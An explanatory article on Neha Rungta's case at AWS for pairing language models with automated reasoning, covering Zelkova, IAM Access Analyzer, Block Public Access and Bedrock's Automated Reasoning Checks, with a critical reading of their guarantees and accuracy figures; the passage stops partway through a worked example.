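# Neha Rungta's case for combining language models with automated reasoning

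## What does Neha Rungta argue, and where does the argument come from?

Neha Rungta is a computer scientist and a director of applied science at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Her field is automated reasoning, the use of algorithms to prove or refute statements in formal logic, including statements about software and the policies that control access to it. Engineers long reserved these methods for aircraft, spacecraft and computer chips, where one mistake can be disastrous. At AWS, Rungta has applied them to cloud security, and since 2024 she has also argued that they can help make generative AI dependable.

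Rungta's argument is roughly that language models write fluently but can't guarantee that what they write is correct. Some important jobs, such as deciding who may open a file, have rules that people can write down exactly, and software can prove whether a system follows them. She concludes that anyone who wants to use AI for such jobs should combine the language model with these proofs. Rungta has made the case in parts across interviews and talks, most of them at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas. Her colleague Byron Cook, a vice president and distinguished scientist at AWS, has argued for a bolder version. AWS sells products built on the idea, so both have a commercial interest in it.

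### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of its input. These are often true, but the process doesn't guarantee it. Rahul Kumar, an applied science manager at AWS, contrasted LLMs with automated reasoning for students at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Lybrand's (2026) account in *INI Innovators Speakers Series*, an LLM produces a best guess, often even when the prompt gives too little information, whereas automated reasoning uses logic to guarantee the correct answer. That guarantee is relative to the rules that someone supplied.

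Those rules usually take the form of a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Cook gave two examples in a February 2026 interview with All Things Distributed, *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*. In one, a program must call two procedures in strict alternation. In the other, a bank's AI system must never pass information between the bank's consumer and investment wings.

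To test a system against a specification, AWS often uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be made true. Suppose a company's storage policy admits a request if the sender belongs to the company's account, or if the sender's network address begins with "10." The security team wants to keep every outsider out. It asks the solver to satisfy this formula:

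(account = company OR address begins with "10.") AND account ≠ company

The solver immediately finds a solution, an outside account with the address 10.0.0.5. A concrete failing case like this is called a counterexample. If the team deletes the clause about addresses, the formula requires an account that both is and is not the company's, and the solver reports that no solution exists. That result covers every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. Two AWS services that Rungta launched, S3 Block Public Access and IAM Access Analyzer, rely on SMT solving, according to TU Wien's short biography, *Neha Rungta*.

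Neurosymbolic AI means systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as rules, solvers and theorem provers. The term is broad enough that Cook applies it both to training a neural network with the help of Lean, a language and tool for computer-checked proofs, and to filtering a model's answers after it has written them. The two approaches give different guarantees, so a buyer learns little from the term alone about how far to rely on a product.

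### From flight software to cloud permissions

Rungta earned bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at Brigham Young University in Utah. Rungta's thesis dealt with finding errors in concurrent software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Automated reasoning versus machine learning* (2020). Concurrent programs run several strands of work at once, and some of their bugs appear only when the strands interleave in a particular order, so ordinary tests can miss them for years. As a student, Rungta also built a test framework for Java Pathfinder, a model checker, or tool that systematically explores the ways a program can run.

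USENIX's *Neha Rungta, Principal Engineer, Amazon Web Services* dates Rungta's doctorate to 2009. Rungta then worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California on automated program analysis, models of airspace, and symbolic execution, a technique that runs a program on symbols instead of particular values so that one run covers many inputs. The biography for Rungta's 2024 keynote, *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!*, adds that Rungta worked on verifying unmanned space systems and the algorithms that commercial aircraft use to detect conflicts in flight.

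Rungta joined Amazon in 2016, according to AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024), though SiliconANGLE gives 2017. Rungta worked in the Automated Reasoning Group, whose work on AWS's permission system produced IAM Access Analyzer, a service announced in 2019 that shows customers who outside their account can reach their data. The same line of work includes S3 Block Public Access, which keeps stored files from becoming public, and Cedar, a language for writing access policies. Rungta was a principal engineer in 2019 and a senior principal applied scientist by the time of the seminar *Enabling Provable Security at Scale* (2021). *Why enterprise security must anticipate, not chase* (Geronimo, December 2025) gives the latest title on record, director of applied science at AWS Identity.

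Rungta's career parallels the field's development. An AWS scientist writing in Fortune (2025) traced industrial automated reasoning to the 1990s, when engineers began to prove low-level circuits correct in response to the FDIV bug, a flaw that made Intel's Pentium chip get some divisions wrong. Airbus and NASA later applied automated reasoning to safety-critical systems. The scientist's present-day examples include AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that uses Lean to check its mathematical arguments and avoid false ones.

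### Rules learned from data and rules written by people

Rungta's clearest statement of principle came before the generative AI boom, in a re:Invent interview in December 2019, days after Access Analyzer launched. AWS sponsored the segment, and SiliconANGLE wrote it up twice. She called machine learning and automated reasoning "sister fields but on the opposite ends of the spectrum". In machine learning, a computer works out the rules by observing large amounts of data. Automated reasoning applies where a definitive set of rules already exists. People encode those rules, and algorithms reason about them.

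In access control, for example, a machine-learning system could study logs of past access and flag anything unusual, but logs record only what has already happened. If a bad setting has left a folder open and no outsider has tried to open it yet, the logs contain no sign of the problem. Rungta stressed that Access Analyzer doesn't need logs or any history of access. It reads the customer's policies and configuration, applies the encoded rules about how AWS grants access, and determines who could gain access. A customer might learn that John from the marketing team can read a certain file, and then decide whether to allow it.

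The tool leaves the customer to decide whether the access is acceptable. "It's not passing judgment," Rungta said, because access that harms one business may be what another intends. Automated reasoning establishes what the rules permit, but not whether they express what their owner wants.

In SiliconANGLE's *How automated reasoning is making enterprise operations more secure* (2019), the earlier of the two write-ups, Rungta went further and said that there are no unknowns. The abstract of her January 2019 talk, *Provable Security at AWS*, had included a promise of "absolute assurance". The claim about unknowns is easy to defend for access control inside AWS, since AWS itself decides how its permission system interprets a policy, but it is harder to defend for other subjects. Her tone had changed by her December 2024 interview with AIwire, where she said "You don't have the rules of the entire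 world" and talked at length about the work of checking whether the rules for a complex system are right.

Rungta also connected the two "sister fields" in that interview. AWS had just announced Automated Reasoning Checks, a feature of its Bedrock service that checks a language model's output against encoded rules. Rungta explained that the logical models behind such a check are nothing like LLMs. They consist of declarative statements about what is true of a system, what it assumes, and which outputs must hold for given inputs. Some techniques for analyzing them prove formal theorems, others reduce the question to Boolean satisfiability (whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true), and others analyze code.

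### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, with the source of each step, the argument is this:

1. Neural models are useful but unpredictable. Rungta told AIwire that generative AI will transform how people live; the unpredictability is the reporter's point in the same article, so this step is partly a reconstruction.
2. Some domains have definite rules. Rungta said so in the SiliconANGLE interview of 2019, with access control as the example.
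3. Where definite rules exist, software can prove whether a system conforms to them. Rungta described automated reasoning to AIwire as the use of mathematical logic to prove systems correct.
4. Important uses of AI should therefore pair the neural model with such proofs. This conclusion is a reconstruction from Rungta's remarks of 2024 and 2025.

Rungta comes closest to stating the conclusion in MENA TECH's *From reactive to proactive*, a roundtable recorded at re:Invent 2025. She called for "soft but deterministic boundaries" for AI services and agents (AI systems that act through software tools). The boundaries are deterministic in that the same request always gets the same verdict, and soft in that people can revise them as they learn. In her account, automated reasoning lets people state such rules precisely and verify them across many components at once.

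Rungta conceded in the same conversation that no one is forced to use good tools, and that a company can still build a system with improvised, unpredictable authorization. Her remedy is pressure from users. People learned to avoid websites without valid security certificates, and she wants organizations to similarly refuse to connect to AI systems that lack provable authorization.

The four steps have a gap. Even if models are unpredictable, some domains have rules, and software can prove conformity to them, it does not follow that proofs will help with the important uses of AI unless those uses have definite rules. Payments and file permissions meet this condition well, but much of medicine, management and law meets it less well because competent people dispute what the rules require. Cook lists the difficulty of getting groups to agree on rules and their interpretation among the field's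 biggest challenges, and he says AWS met this problem when it tried to define the meaning of its own policy language. Rungta's case is therefore strongest where a single institution writes the rules and has the authority to settle what they mean.

Rungta's 2025 re:Invent talk, which Kazuya published as a machine transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, also complicates the picture. She distinguished intentions, which depend on somebody remembering to act, from mechanisms, which work without anyone remembering. On a freeway, the painted lines are intentions and the concrete barriers are mechanisms. In the talk, an AI agent played the part of the barrier, where one would expect the mathematical proof.

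The example was Daffodil, an internal AWS permissions library that AWS has proved correct. Rungta pointed out that the proof doesn't help a team that has never heard of the library, and that teams often leave such routine matters out of their design documents. The AWS Security Agent therefore reads proposed code and flags a new service that doesn't use Daffodil. In a second demonstration, it compared a fictional service's design with a list of security requirements and classified eleven as irrelevant, five as met, two as impossible to decide from the document, and one as violated.

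So logic can constrain a model, and a model can also bring proven components to the people who need them. Rungta offered proof that Daffodil is correct, but not that the agent's reviews are. The agent is a mechanism in that it runs every time, which improves on relying on an engineer to remember, but it can still overlook a violation.

### Rungta, Cook and AWS

Rungta describes the combination without using the word "neurosymbolic" in the SiliconANGLE and AIwire interviews, at the MENA TECH roundtable and in the 2025 talk. No interview or talk in which she uses the word has turned up.

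Cook uses the label freely, and in an interview with VentureBeat he offered it as the name for mixing symbolic, structured thinking with neural networks. He told Runtime (2025), a technology newsletter, that generative tools are easy to start with but lack the guarantees that critical work needs. The older reasoning tools had the guarantees, he said, but needed "five genius PhDs" to look after them. His argument that each technology makes up for the other's weakness differs somewhat from Rungta's of 2019, though she too promised that customers would need no expertise. AWS kept that promise with Access Analyzer, a one-click product whose rules it had encoded in advance. Cook expects language models to help customers build and understand specifications of their own.

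Cook also draws a stronger conclusion, saying in the February 2026 interview that "the only way to deliver that much-needed trust is through neurosymbolic AI." He limits the claim to uses where trust matters, such as a bank letting agents move money, and excludes uses such as getting help with a poem. Even so, "only" is hard to defend. If trust means a mathematical guarantee, the claim is close to true by definition, because such a guarantee requires a proof. But if trust means whatever makes a sensible organization willing to deploy a system, then testing, human review and a good track record can also supply it, as they do for most software and most employees. Cook himself credits AWS's checks on text with accuracy of "up to 99%", which is a track record rather than a certainty. Rungta says nothing in these interviews that commits her to Cook's stronger claim.

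AWS has adopted Cook's vocabulary. In the job notice *Applied Scientist, NeuroSymbolic*, Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group sought staff to work on "neuro-symbolic" tools that combine automated reasoning with machine learning. On December 1, 2026, Brooker's *Project C2* (2026) presented an AWS project that uses neurosymbolic AI to find and fix rare bugs in open-source software.

The company's chief executive, Matt Garman, used arithmetic to make the case for trust in a keynote that week. In *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, Mzekandaba (2026) reported that Garman introduced AWS Greenlight, a product for controlling agents, and said customers commonly name a lack of trust as what keeps their agents out of production. Garman said an agent that errs on 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. The Figure is closer to 37%, which is 0.999 multiplied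 by itself 1,000 times. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error makes the task fail, so it is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes.

The arithmetic shows why even a small error rate is a problem in long tasks, but it doesn't show that proof is the only solution. Cutting the error rate to 0.001% by any means, including a better model, would raise the chance of a run without errors to 99%. Blocking a forbidden step also doesn't complete the task. If a rule stops an agent from sending money to the wrong account, it prevents harm, but the right account still hasn't been paid.

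## What does a mathematical proof guarantee, and what does it leave to trust?

S3 Block Public Access and IAM Access Analyzer both depend on Zelkova, a tool that AWS built to answer questions about access policies. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, a 2018 paper by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, including Rungta, describes the tool. Some customers had been checking their policies by searching the text for warning signs, such as a wildcard that opens a file to everyone. These searches miss problems because a policy's effect depends on how its statements interact. Other customers tried to list every possible request, but there were far too many. Zelkova translates the policy into a formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy grants, and passes the formula to an SMT solver.

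### From policy to formula

An AWS policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions by certain users on certain resources, sometimes under further conditions. AWS refuses every request by default. An allow statement overrides the default, a deny statement overrides any allow statement, and the order of the statements makes no difference. The formula for a whole policy therefore has a simple shape:

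(allow₁ OR allow₂ OR …) AND NOT (deny₁ OR deny₂ OR …)

Suppose policy P has two allow statements, one for requests from account A and one for requests from organization O, a group of accounts under one owner. The security team wants to keep everyone else out, so it has the solver search for an exception:

(account = A OR organization = O) AND account ≠ A AND organization ≠ O

No request satisfies this formula. A request from A fails the second condition, a request from O fails the third, and a request from anywhere else fails the first. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that P holds for every possible request. It reaches this result by reasoning about the formula, without checking each request.

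Now an administrator adds a careless third statement, which admits any user with the tag "department = finance". The formula becomes:

(account = A OR organization = O OR department = finance) AND account ≠ A AND organization ≠ O

This time the solver returns a counterexample, a user from account B who belongs to no organization and has the finance tag. The threat is realistic because anyone can open an AWS account and put that tag on a user, as AWS explains in *Understanding S3 Block Public Access*.

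The administrator could delete the new statement or add a deny statement for every request from outside both A and O. Either repair makes the formula unsatisfiable, but the second leaves the alarming finance rule in the text. A policy can also look safer than it is. Backes and colleagues describe a university course whose policy lets everyone read the course folder but denies students the exam answers. The policy looks strict, but any member of the public who isn't a student can read the answers.

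Real policies also contain wildcards, dates and ranges of network addresses. Wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. The policies people write are usually much easier than the worst case, and Zelkova answered 99% of questions about them in under 160 milliseconds.

### A billion queries a day

In 2022 Rungta reported that Zelkova had grown from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion in five years. The main obstacle had been the specification. Zelkova originally took a policy and a specification and returned yes or no, so somebody had to work out in advance what counted as acceptable. The answer didn't show whether the specification itself was right.

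Rungta's team replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?" The software now produces a short list of findings, and a person decides whether each one is intended. One of Rungta's examples is a policy that allows requests from network a, network b or organization 2, and then denies requests from network b unless they come from organization 1. Zelkova reduces it to three findings:

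- network a has access;
- organization 2 has access;
- network b has access if the request comes from organization 1.

The list is safe to rely on because nobody outside it has access. The second finding is slightly too broad, since the policy refuses organization 2 on network b. Rungta's team accepted the imprecision because an exact list would need exceptions, which make findings harder to judge.

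Access Analyzer treats the customer's account as a zone of trust and reports only access from outside it. Rungta wrote that this idea took a couple of years to find, though it looks obvious in hindsight. The one-click service repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes, and periodically in case it missed a change. Rungta credited these features with bringing the volume to a billion queries.

At that volume, a slow solver can do as much harm as a wrong one. Zelkova sends each query to several solvers and takes the first answer. If no answer arrives within 30 seconds, Zelkova must classify the data as public as a precaution, and Block Public Access may then shut out legitimate users. Rungta gave the example of a smart lock that relies on these checks. If a new solver version times out on a query that the old version could solve, the owner may be locked out of the house despite having changed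 nothing.

AWS tried to replace a solver called CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. In a test on about 15,000 queries, an early version of cvc5 solved some that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 could solve. Even after a fix to cvc5, CVC4 was twice as fast on many of the easier queries. AWS ended up running both, which meant more software to maintain and one more solver that had to be correct.

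A wrong "satisfiable" is easy to catch, because the solver supplies a request that anyone can test against the policy. "Unsatisfiable" comes with no such example, yet the security promise depends on it. A solver can support that answer with a proof that a separate program checks, which was one reason AWS wanted cvc5. But producing and checking proofs takes time, and Rungta named fast proof production as an open problem. She also asked for more predictable running times and for languages in which non-specialists could state their own problems. AWS tested new solver versions extensively before deploying them, so some of the confidence in Zelkova's proofs came from ordinary testing.

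### The promise of Block Public Access

In a December 2024 interview with BigDATAwire, Rungta said that customers who turn on S3 Block Public Access are assured that their bucket (Amazon's term for a container of stored files) will never give the public unrestricted access, even as AWS adds new features.

A proof about today's policy can't guarantee that a bucket will stay private, since the customer may change the policy tomorrow and AWS may change the policy language. AWS therefore runs Zelkova each time someone tries to attach or edit a policy, and rejects the update if it would make the bucket public. When AWS extends the policy language, its experts must also update Zelkova's translation, which Rungta described in 2022 as slow and careful work. The guarantee about the future therefore depends partly on AWS continuing to do this work well.

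The guarantee also depends on what "public" means. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, including Rungta, 2024) calls the exact definition the central design decision in the product. The definition has to match customers' intuitions, be precise enough for a solver, and require no extra information from them.

AWS chose to define "public" by trust. A policy that admits an organization with hundreds of thousands of users isn't public, because somebody owns and controls the organization. In AWS's contrasting example, a policy is public even though it admits only users named Alice who carry a finance tag, use two-factor authentication and connect from one private network address, because a stranger can set up all of this in their own account.

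*Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) presented the original check, which removed the trusted parts of a policy and had a solver look for any remaining access. Treating each internet address as a separate party made some harmless policies look public, because a company may own millions of addresses. But a policy could also list hundreds of large blocks that together cover the whole internet. After talking to customers, AWS set the limit at 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses.

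Solvers couldn't count that many addresses quickly enough, so D'Antoni and colleagues grouped the addresses that a policy treats alike. The solver tests one address from each group and adds up the sizes of the groups the policy allows. In their example, the policy allows groups of 16,777,216 and 33,554,432 addresses, so it is public. The method took less than three seconds on 99.999% of the 700,000 policies they tried.

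The count of addresses a policy admits is exact, but the limit for calling the policy "not public" is a judgment. A policy that admits 16,777,216 addresses passes and would fail with one more. A customer who took "not public" to mean "only my staff" would be misreading a correct proof.

### Proved and still wrong

Even when a proof establishes the right property, its guarantee depends on the model of the system and the tools that check the proof. In *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Cook, Kathleen Fisher gave an example of a faulty model. Fisher led a project on secure military software at DARPA, the US defense research agency. Her example was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, which at first relied on assumptions about its parser, the part that reads the source code. Some of those assumptions were false, and the developers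 had to fix them.

AWS has closed one such gap. Zelkova analyzes a model of the authorization engine, the software that grants or refuses each request. AWS later wrote a formal specification of the engine's behavior, built a new engine, and proved that it meets the specification. Cook wrote in AWS's *An unexpected discovery* that the company deployed the new engine, which handles more than 1.2 billion requests a second, and no one noticed the change. On the podcast, he explained that "correct" here means faithful to the same definition of the policy language that underlies Access Analyzer. If that definition differed from what customers understand a rule to mean, the proof wouldn't reveal it.

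A proof about the compiler or the processor would remove some of the remaining assumptions, but never all of them. Cook said that proofs are "only ever raising assurance" and that nobody gets to 100%. His claim is more modest and easier to defend than the "absolute assurance" in the abstract of Rungta's 2019 talk.

The tools can fail too. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, and its real proof is very long. The firm had found that one of Lean's text functions gave different results in its logical definition and in its compiled code. It combined the two results to derive that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so Lean accepted a "proof"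 of Fermat's theorem a few lines long.

The flaw was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks logical steps. The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the report. A standard command that lists a proof's assumptions showed that this proof relied on the compiler. An expert would have known to run that command, but someone who looked only at the checkmarks would have been fooled.

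A proof can also be valid when the theorem doesn't mean what it appears to mean. As a joke, Ballard and Loreaux (2023) posted a few lines of code on a forum for Lean users that redefine every power of a number as 1. Fermat's Last Theorem then means only that 1 + 1 does not equal 1, which Lean proves immediately. The text of the theorem still looks right, so a reader has to check the definitions as well.

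Proved software has nevertheless withstood serious attack. In Fisher's DARPA project, hackers broke into the original software of a Boeing military helicopter. Researchers then rebuilt the software around seL4, a proved kernel that keeps programs in separate compartments. The hackers got full control of the camera's compartment while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board. They could crash the camera software, but the pilots noticed nothing. Fisher added that attacking through the hardware or throwing a rock at the rotors might still work.

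### Cheaper proofs, but cheaper rules?

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 100,000. Rungta said in the 2024 interview that this kind of effort had kept automated reasoning in fields where mistakes are catastrophic. Computation was less of an obstacle than developing and testing the rules, which takes people who know both the logic and the subject.

The expertise required depends on the tool. Galois, a research company, explains in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that SMT solvers accept only a simple logical language, which makes them predictable enough for AWS to run them a billion times a day without anyone writing a proof by hand. Tools like Lean can express far more mathematics but are notoriously hard to use.

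In 2026 AI systems took over much of that work. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of AI agents had written it in 11 days, with occasional direction from a researcher. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant of £1 million for a less complete version. He independently checked Anthropic's proof and confirmed it in *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, though he wondered whether the company had spent more than his grant.

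Both kept falling, and in November Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours while generating a third as much text. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the agents in the second run started with 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed, and 47 results from the first run.

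The other large project of the autumn was the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the basic building blocks of symmetry whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff and dozens of agents produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to replace one flawed argument with a different one in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

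These projects greatly reduce the need for experts who can write proofs, one of the difficulties Rungta described. They provide less evidence about how hard it is to get the rules right. In the Fermat project, according to Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote just one line of formal text, the statement of the theorem. A program then confirmed that it matched the version in Lean's main mathematical library. Few businesses have a one-line specification that everybody already agrees on.

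Specifications may also be getting easier to write. The agents wrote the 29,511 theorems in the proof themselves, and they usually had other agents check that a statement was true before starting work on it. This caught several false statements early. When proofs take little effort, a company can also try out a draft rule, look at the counterexamples and revise it. Cook suggests writing down the property that would have prevented each security incident and checking it from then on.

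But the agents could test their statements against mathematical truth, and no such test can determine who should be able to read a payroll file. A rule that lets the whole finance department read the file may be consistent and easy to verify, yet still not be what the company wants. That is why AWS had to talk to customers before it could fix the limit on internet addresses. Rungta said that nobody has the rules of the entire world, and faster proofs can only partly solve that problem.

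Cook made a similar point by imagining a tool that correctly answers any question about a program. Someone could ask it 5,000 questions, like all the answers, and never ask the 5,001st, which would have exposed a problem. Access Analyzer largely avoids this because one question, "who has access?", covers most of what a customer needs to know about a policy. No single question does the same for a company's rules on medical leave, and somebody must first translate those rules from ordinary language into logic.

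## How can logic check what a language model writes?

Automated Reasoning Checks, the Bedrock feature that Rungta explained to the press at its preview in December 2024, uses language models for most of that translation. Researchers call the machine translation of ordinary language into logic autoformalization. The feature translates a company's rules when the company uploads them, and translates a chatbot's answer whenever one needs checking. An SMT solver then compares the translated answer with the translated rules. AWS vouches for the solver's work in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* but warns that the translation may contain errors.

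### From a handbook to a finding

The process has five steps:

1. A company uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. An LLM works through it passage by passage and writes variables, such as months of service, and rules that connect them.
2. People review the rules. They can read them in structured English, trace each one to the sentence it came from, and try out test questions.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, several LLMs separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (what the answer asserts).
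4. The solver works out whether the rules and premises together prove the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
5. The service returns a finding, along with the rules or scenarios behind it.

A finding of "valid" means the claim follows from the rules and premises, and "invalid" means it contradicts them. "Satisfiable" means the claim would be right in some circumstances and wrong in others. The service returns "impossible" if the premises conflict with each other or with the rules, and "translation ambiguous" if the LLMs translate the text differently. Two other labels cover text that is too complex and text that the policy's variables can't express.

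AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that the service doesn't block anything, so the company's own software must decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question. In some of Bedrock's interfaces, developers must also mark the text they want checked. If they forget, the request succeeds without any check or error message.

### A part-time worker asks about leave

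AWS illustrates the method with a rule about parental leave:

IF full-time AND months of service > 12 THEN eligible

Suppose a part-time employee with 14 months' service asks a chatbot about leave, and the chatbot says that they qualify. The LLMs translate the exchange like this:

Premises: full-time = false, months of service = 14
Claim: eligible = true

The answer is wrong, but the solver returns only "satisfiable". The rule makes full-time staff with enough service eligible, and it leaves open whether anyone else is. To catch the mistake, the policy also needs the converse:

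IF eligible THEN full-time AND months of service > 12

Now the claim implies that the employee works full-time, which contradicts the premises, so the solver returns "invalid" and cites the rule. A handbook may state only that full-time staff with over a year's service can take leave, leaving readers to infer that nobody else can. Whoever formalizes the handbook has to make that explicit.

Next, suppose the translation loses the word "part-time", so that the only premise is 14 months of service. The solver finds one scenario in which the employee is full-time and eligible, and another in which they are part-time and not eligible, so it returns "satisfiable" again. The service hasn't approved the wrong answer, and comparing the scenarios shows which fact is missing. AWS suggests adding the condition to the answer, asking the user about it, or showing the answer with a caveat.

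A wrong approval takes a different error. If the LLM that read the handbook overlooked the full-time condition, the rule becomes:

IF months of service > 12 THEN eligible

The policy then has no variable for working hours, so the translation can't represent "part-time". Since 14 is more than 12, the solver returns "valid", and its proof is correct for the rules it received. Even with the right rules, the solver can return "valid" for a wrong answer if the LLMs set "full-time" to true, perhaps because the employee wrote "I work full days on Mondays and Tuesdays".

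AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a similar example, in which a student claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service may mark the claim as valid. It lists the text it couldn't translate, but a developer who looks only at the word "valid" will miss that list.

AWS's main protection against such errors is to have three LLMs translate each exchange and, by default, to require all three to agree. The solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing, which is a stricter test than whether they lead to the same verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that two translations can mean different things and still produce the same verdict, with the solver right both times. Comparing three translations will often catch a slip in one of them, but not a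 misreading that all three LLMs share or a condition missing from the rules they all work from.

### What the 99% measures

AWS made Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025 with a launch post titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In a shorter notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". Neither post defines accuracy or names a test. AWS was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

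The closest published figure comes from AWS scientists. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports "soundness" above 99%. The fuller results below come from the version that An, Bayless and colleagues wrote for CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. Cook co-wrote both versions, and Rungta co-wrote neither.

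In logic, a sound checker never declares anything valid that isn't. An and colleagues turned this into a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

They used 391 questions about 59 documents from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions whose answers hold only under stated conditions. To get wrong answers, they removed conditions, reversed claims or merged contradictory conditions. This gave them 377 correct answers and 186 that the checker shouldn't approve. They ran the checker three times on each answer, and it wrongly approved 10 times in 1,689 decisions, a soundness of 99.4%.

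A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure, so the paper also reports recall, the share of correct answers that the checker confirms. Recall was 14.9%, and plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The checker failed to confirm about 85% of the correct answers in this test, though most readers would take "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" to mean that it recognizes nearly all of them.

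The checker approved 179 answers, and 10 of them, or about one in 18, were wrong, so 99.4% is also not the chance that an approved answer is right. But a third of the answers in the test were deliberately wrong. If a chatbot got only 5% of its answers wrong, and the checker performed as it did here, about 0.6% of the approved answers would be wrong. That would be a real improvement, though the authors acknowledge that the errors they created for the test may not resemble the ones chatbots make.

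An alternative is to ask another language model whether the answer is right. The paper reports a test of this approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. It also reports a test of SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies among several responses from a model.

| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Soundness | Correct answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's checks, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
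| AWS's checks, three must agree | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| LLM judge, one verdict | 35 | 97.9% | 35.4% |
| LLM judge, three must agree | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| LLM judge, extended thinking | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% |

With a single translation, the logical check made only slightly fewer wrong approvals than the LLM judge (27 versus 35), and it confirmed fewer correct answers. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals to 10, while requiring three judges to agree cut them only to 30. This is plausibly because judges can reach the same wrong verdict for different reasons, whereas those differences show up in formal translations. Language models have improved since, which could help both the judges and the translators, so the gap may have changed.

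### Review and rewriting

The rules in that test came straight from the software, with no human review. For a separate case study, An and colleagues formalized an airline's refund policy and then spent several hours correcting the result. Over 62 test cases, recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The soundness of 100% doesn't prove much, because only 18 of the cases were answers the checker should have refused, and the researchers had used some of the test cases while making their corrections. The rise in recall is better evidence that review helps.

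The airline's policy starts with the statement that passengers who didn't travel get no refund if their flight operated. Later it makes exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to board. The software had turned the opening sentence into a rule without exceptions. When someone tested a question about denied boarding, the service returned "impossible" and showed the two conflicting rules, which led the reviewers to the error.

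Other problems needed someone to decide what the airline meant, which a solver can't do. For example, the policy offered refunds for delays of at least five hours, but didn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight could still claim one.

Mike Miller, a director of product management at AWS, said in PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI’s Hallucinations* that automated reasoning once took an "army" of experts a year or more to deploy, and now takes minutes. That may be true of drafting the rules, but reviewing them takes longer, and longer documents need more review. In another of the AWS paper's tests, a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Rungta said in a 2024 interview with BigDATAwire that automated reasoning would get easier and cheaper to apply as language models became smaller and better tuned to particular subjects.

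A company's software can also send an unconfirmed answer back to the chatbot, listing the rules the answer broke or the conditions it left out, so the chatbot can try again. On six businesses' policies, which people had reviewed, three rounds raised the share of answers found valid from 9% to 46%. On the ConditionalQA questions, with unreviewed rules, ten rounds raised it only from 10.5% to 23.6%.

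Each retry also creates another chance of approving a wrong answer. The ConditionalQA set included 14 questions that the documents don't answer, so no confident answer to them could be right. After ten rounds, AWS's checks had approved an answer to one of them. A panel of three LLM judges had approved answers to nine, and three other LLM-based methods had approved answers to all 14. Retries are slow as well, since each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. Zelkova usually answers in a fraction of a second, but the policies it reads are already in a formal language.

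### Why not just give the model the rules?

When AWS previewed the feature, Peter van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems and teaches at Leiden University, called it interesting and original. But he warned in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* that it was no "generic silver bullet against all forms of hallucinations". He expected it to be useful in narrow domains with known rules, but wondered why a company wouldn't give those rules directly to the chatbot. He suggested that some companies may want a separate layer of control or audit.

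A model can have the rules and still misapply them, as an example from the AWS paper shows. A park charges $50, with 25% off in the low season. Seniors get a further 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit. The total is $35.75, so the chatbot answers no.

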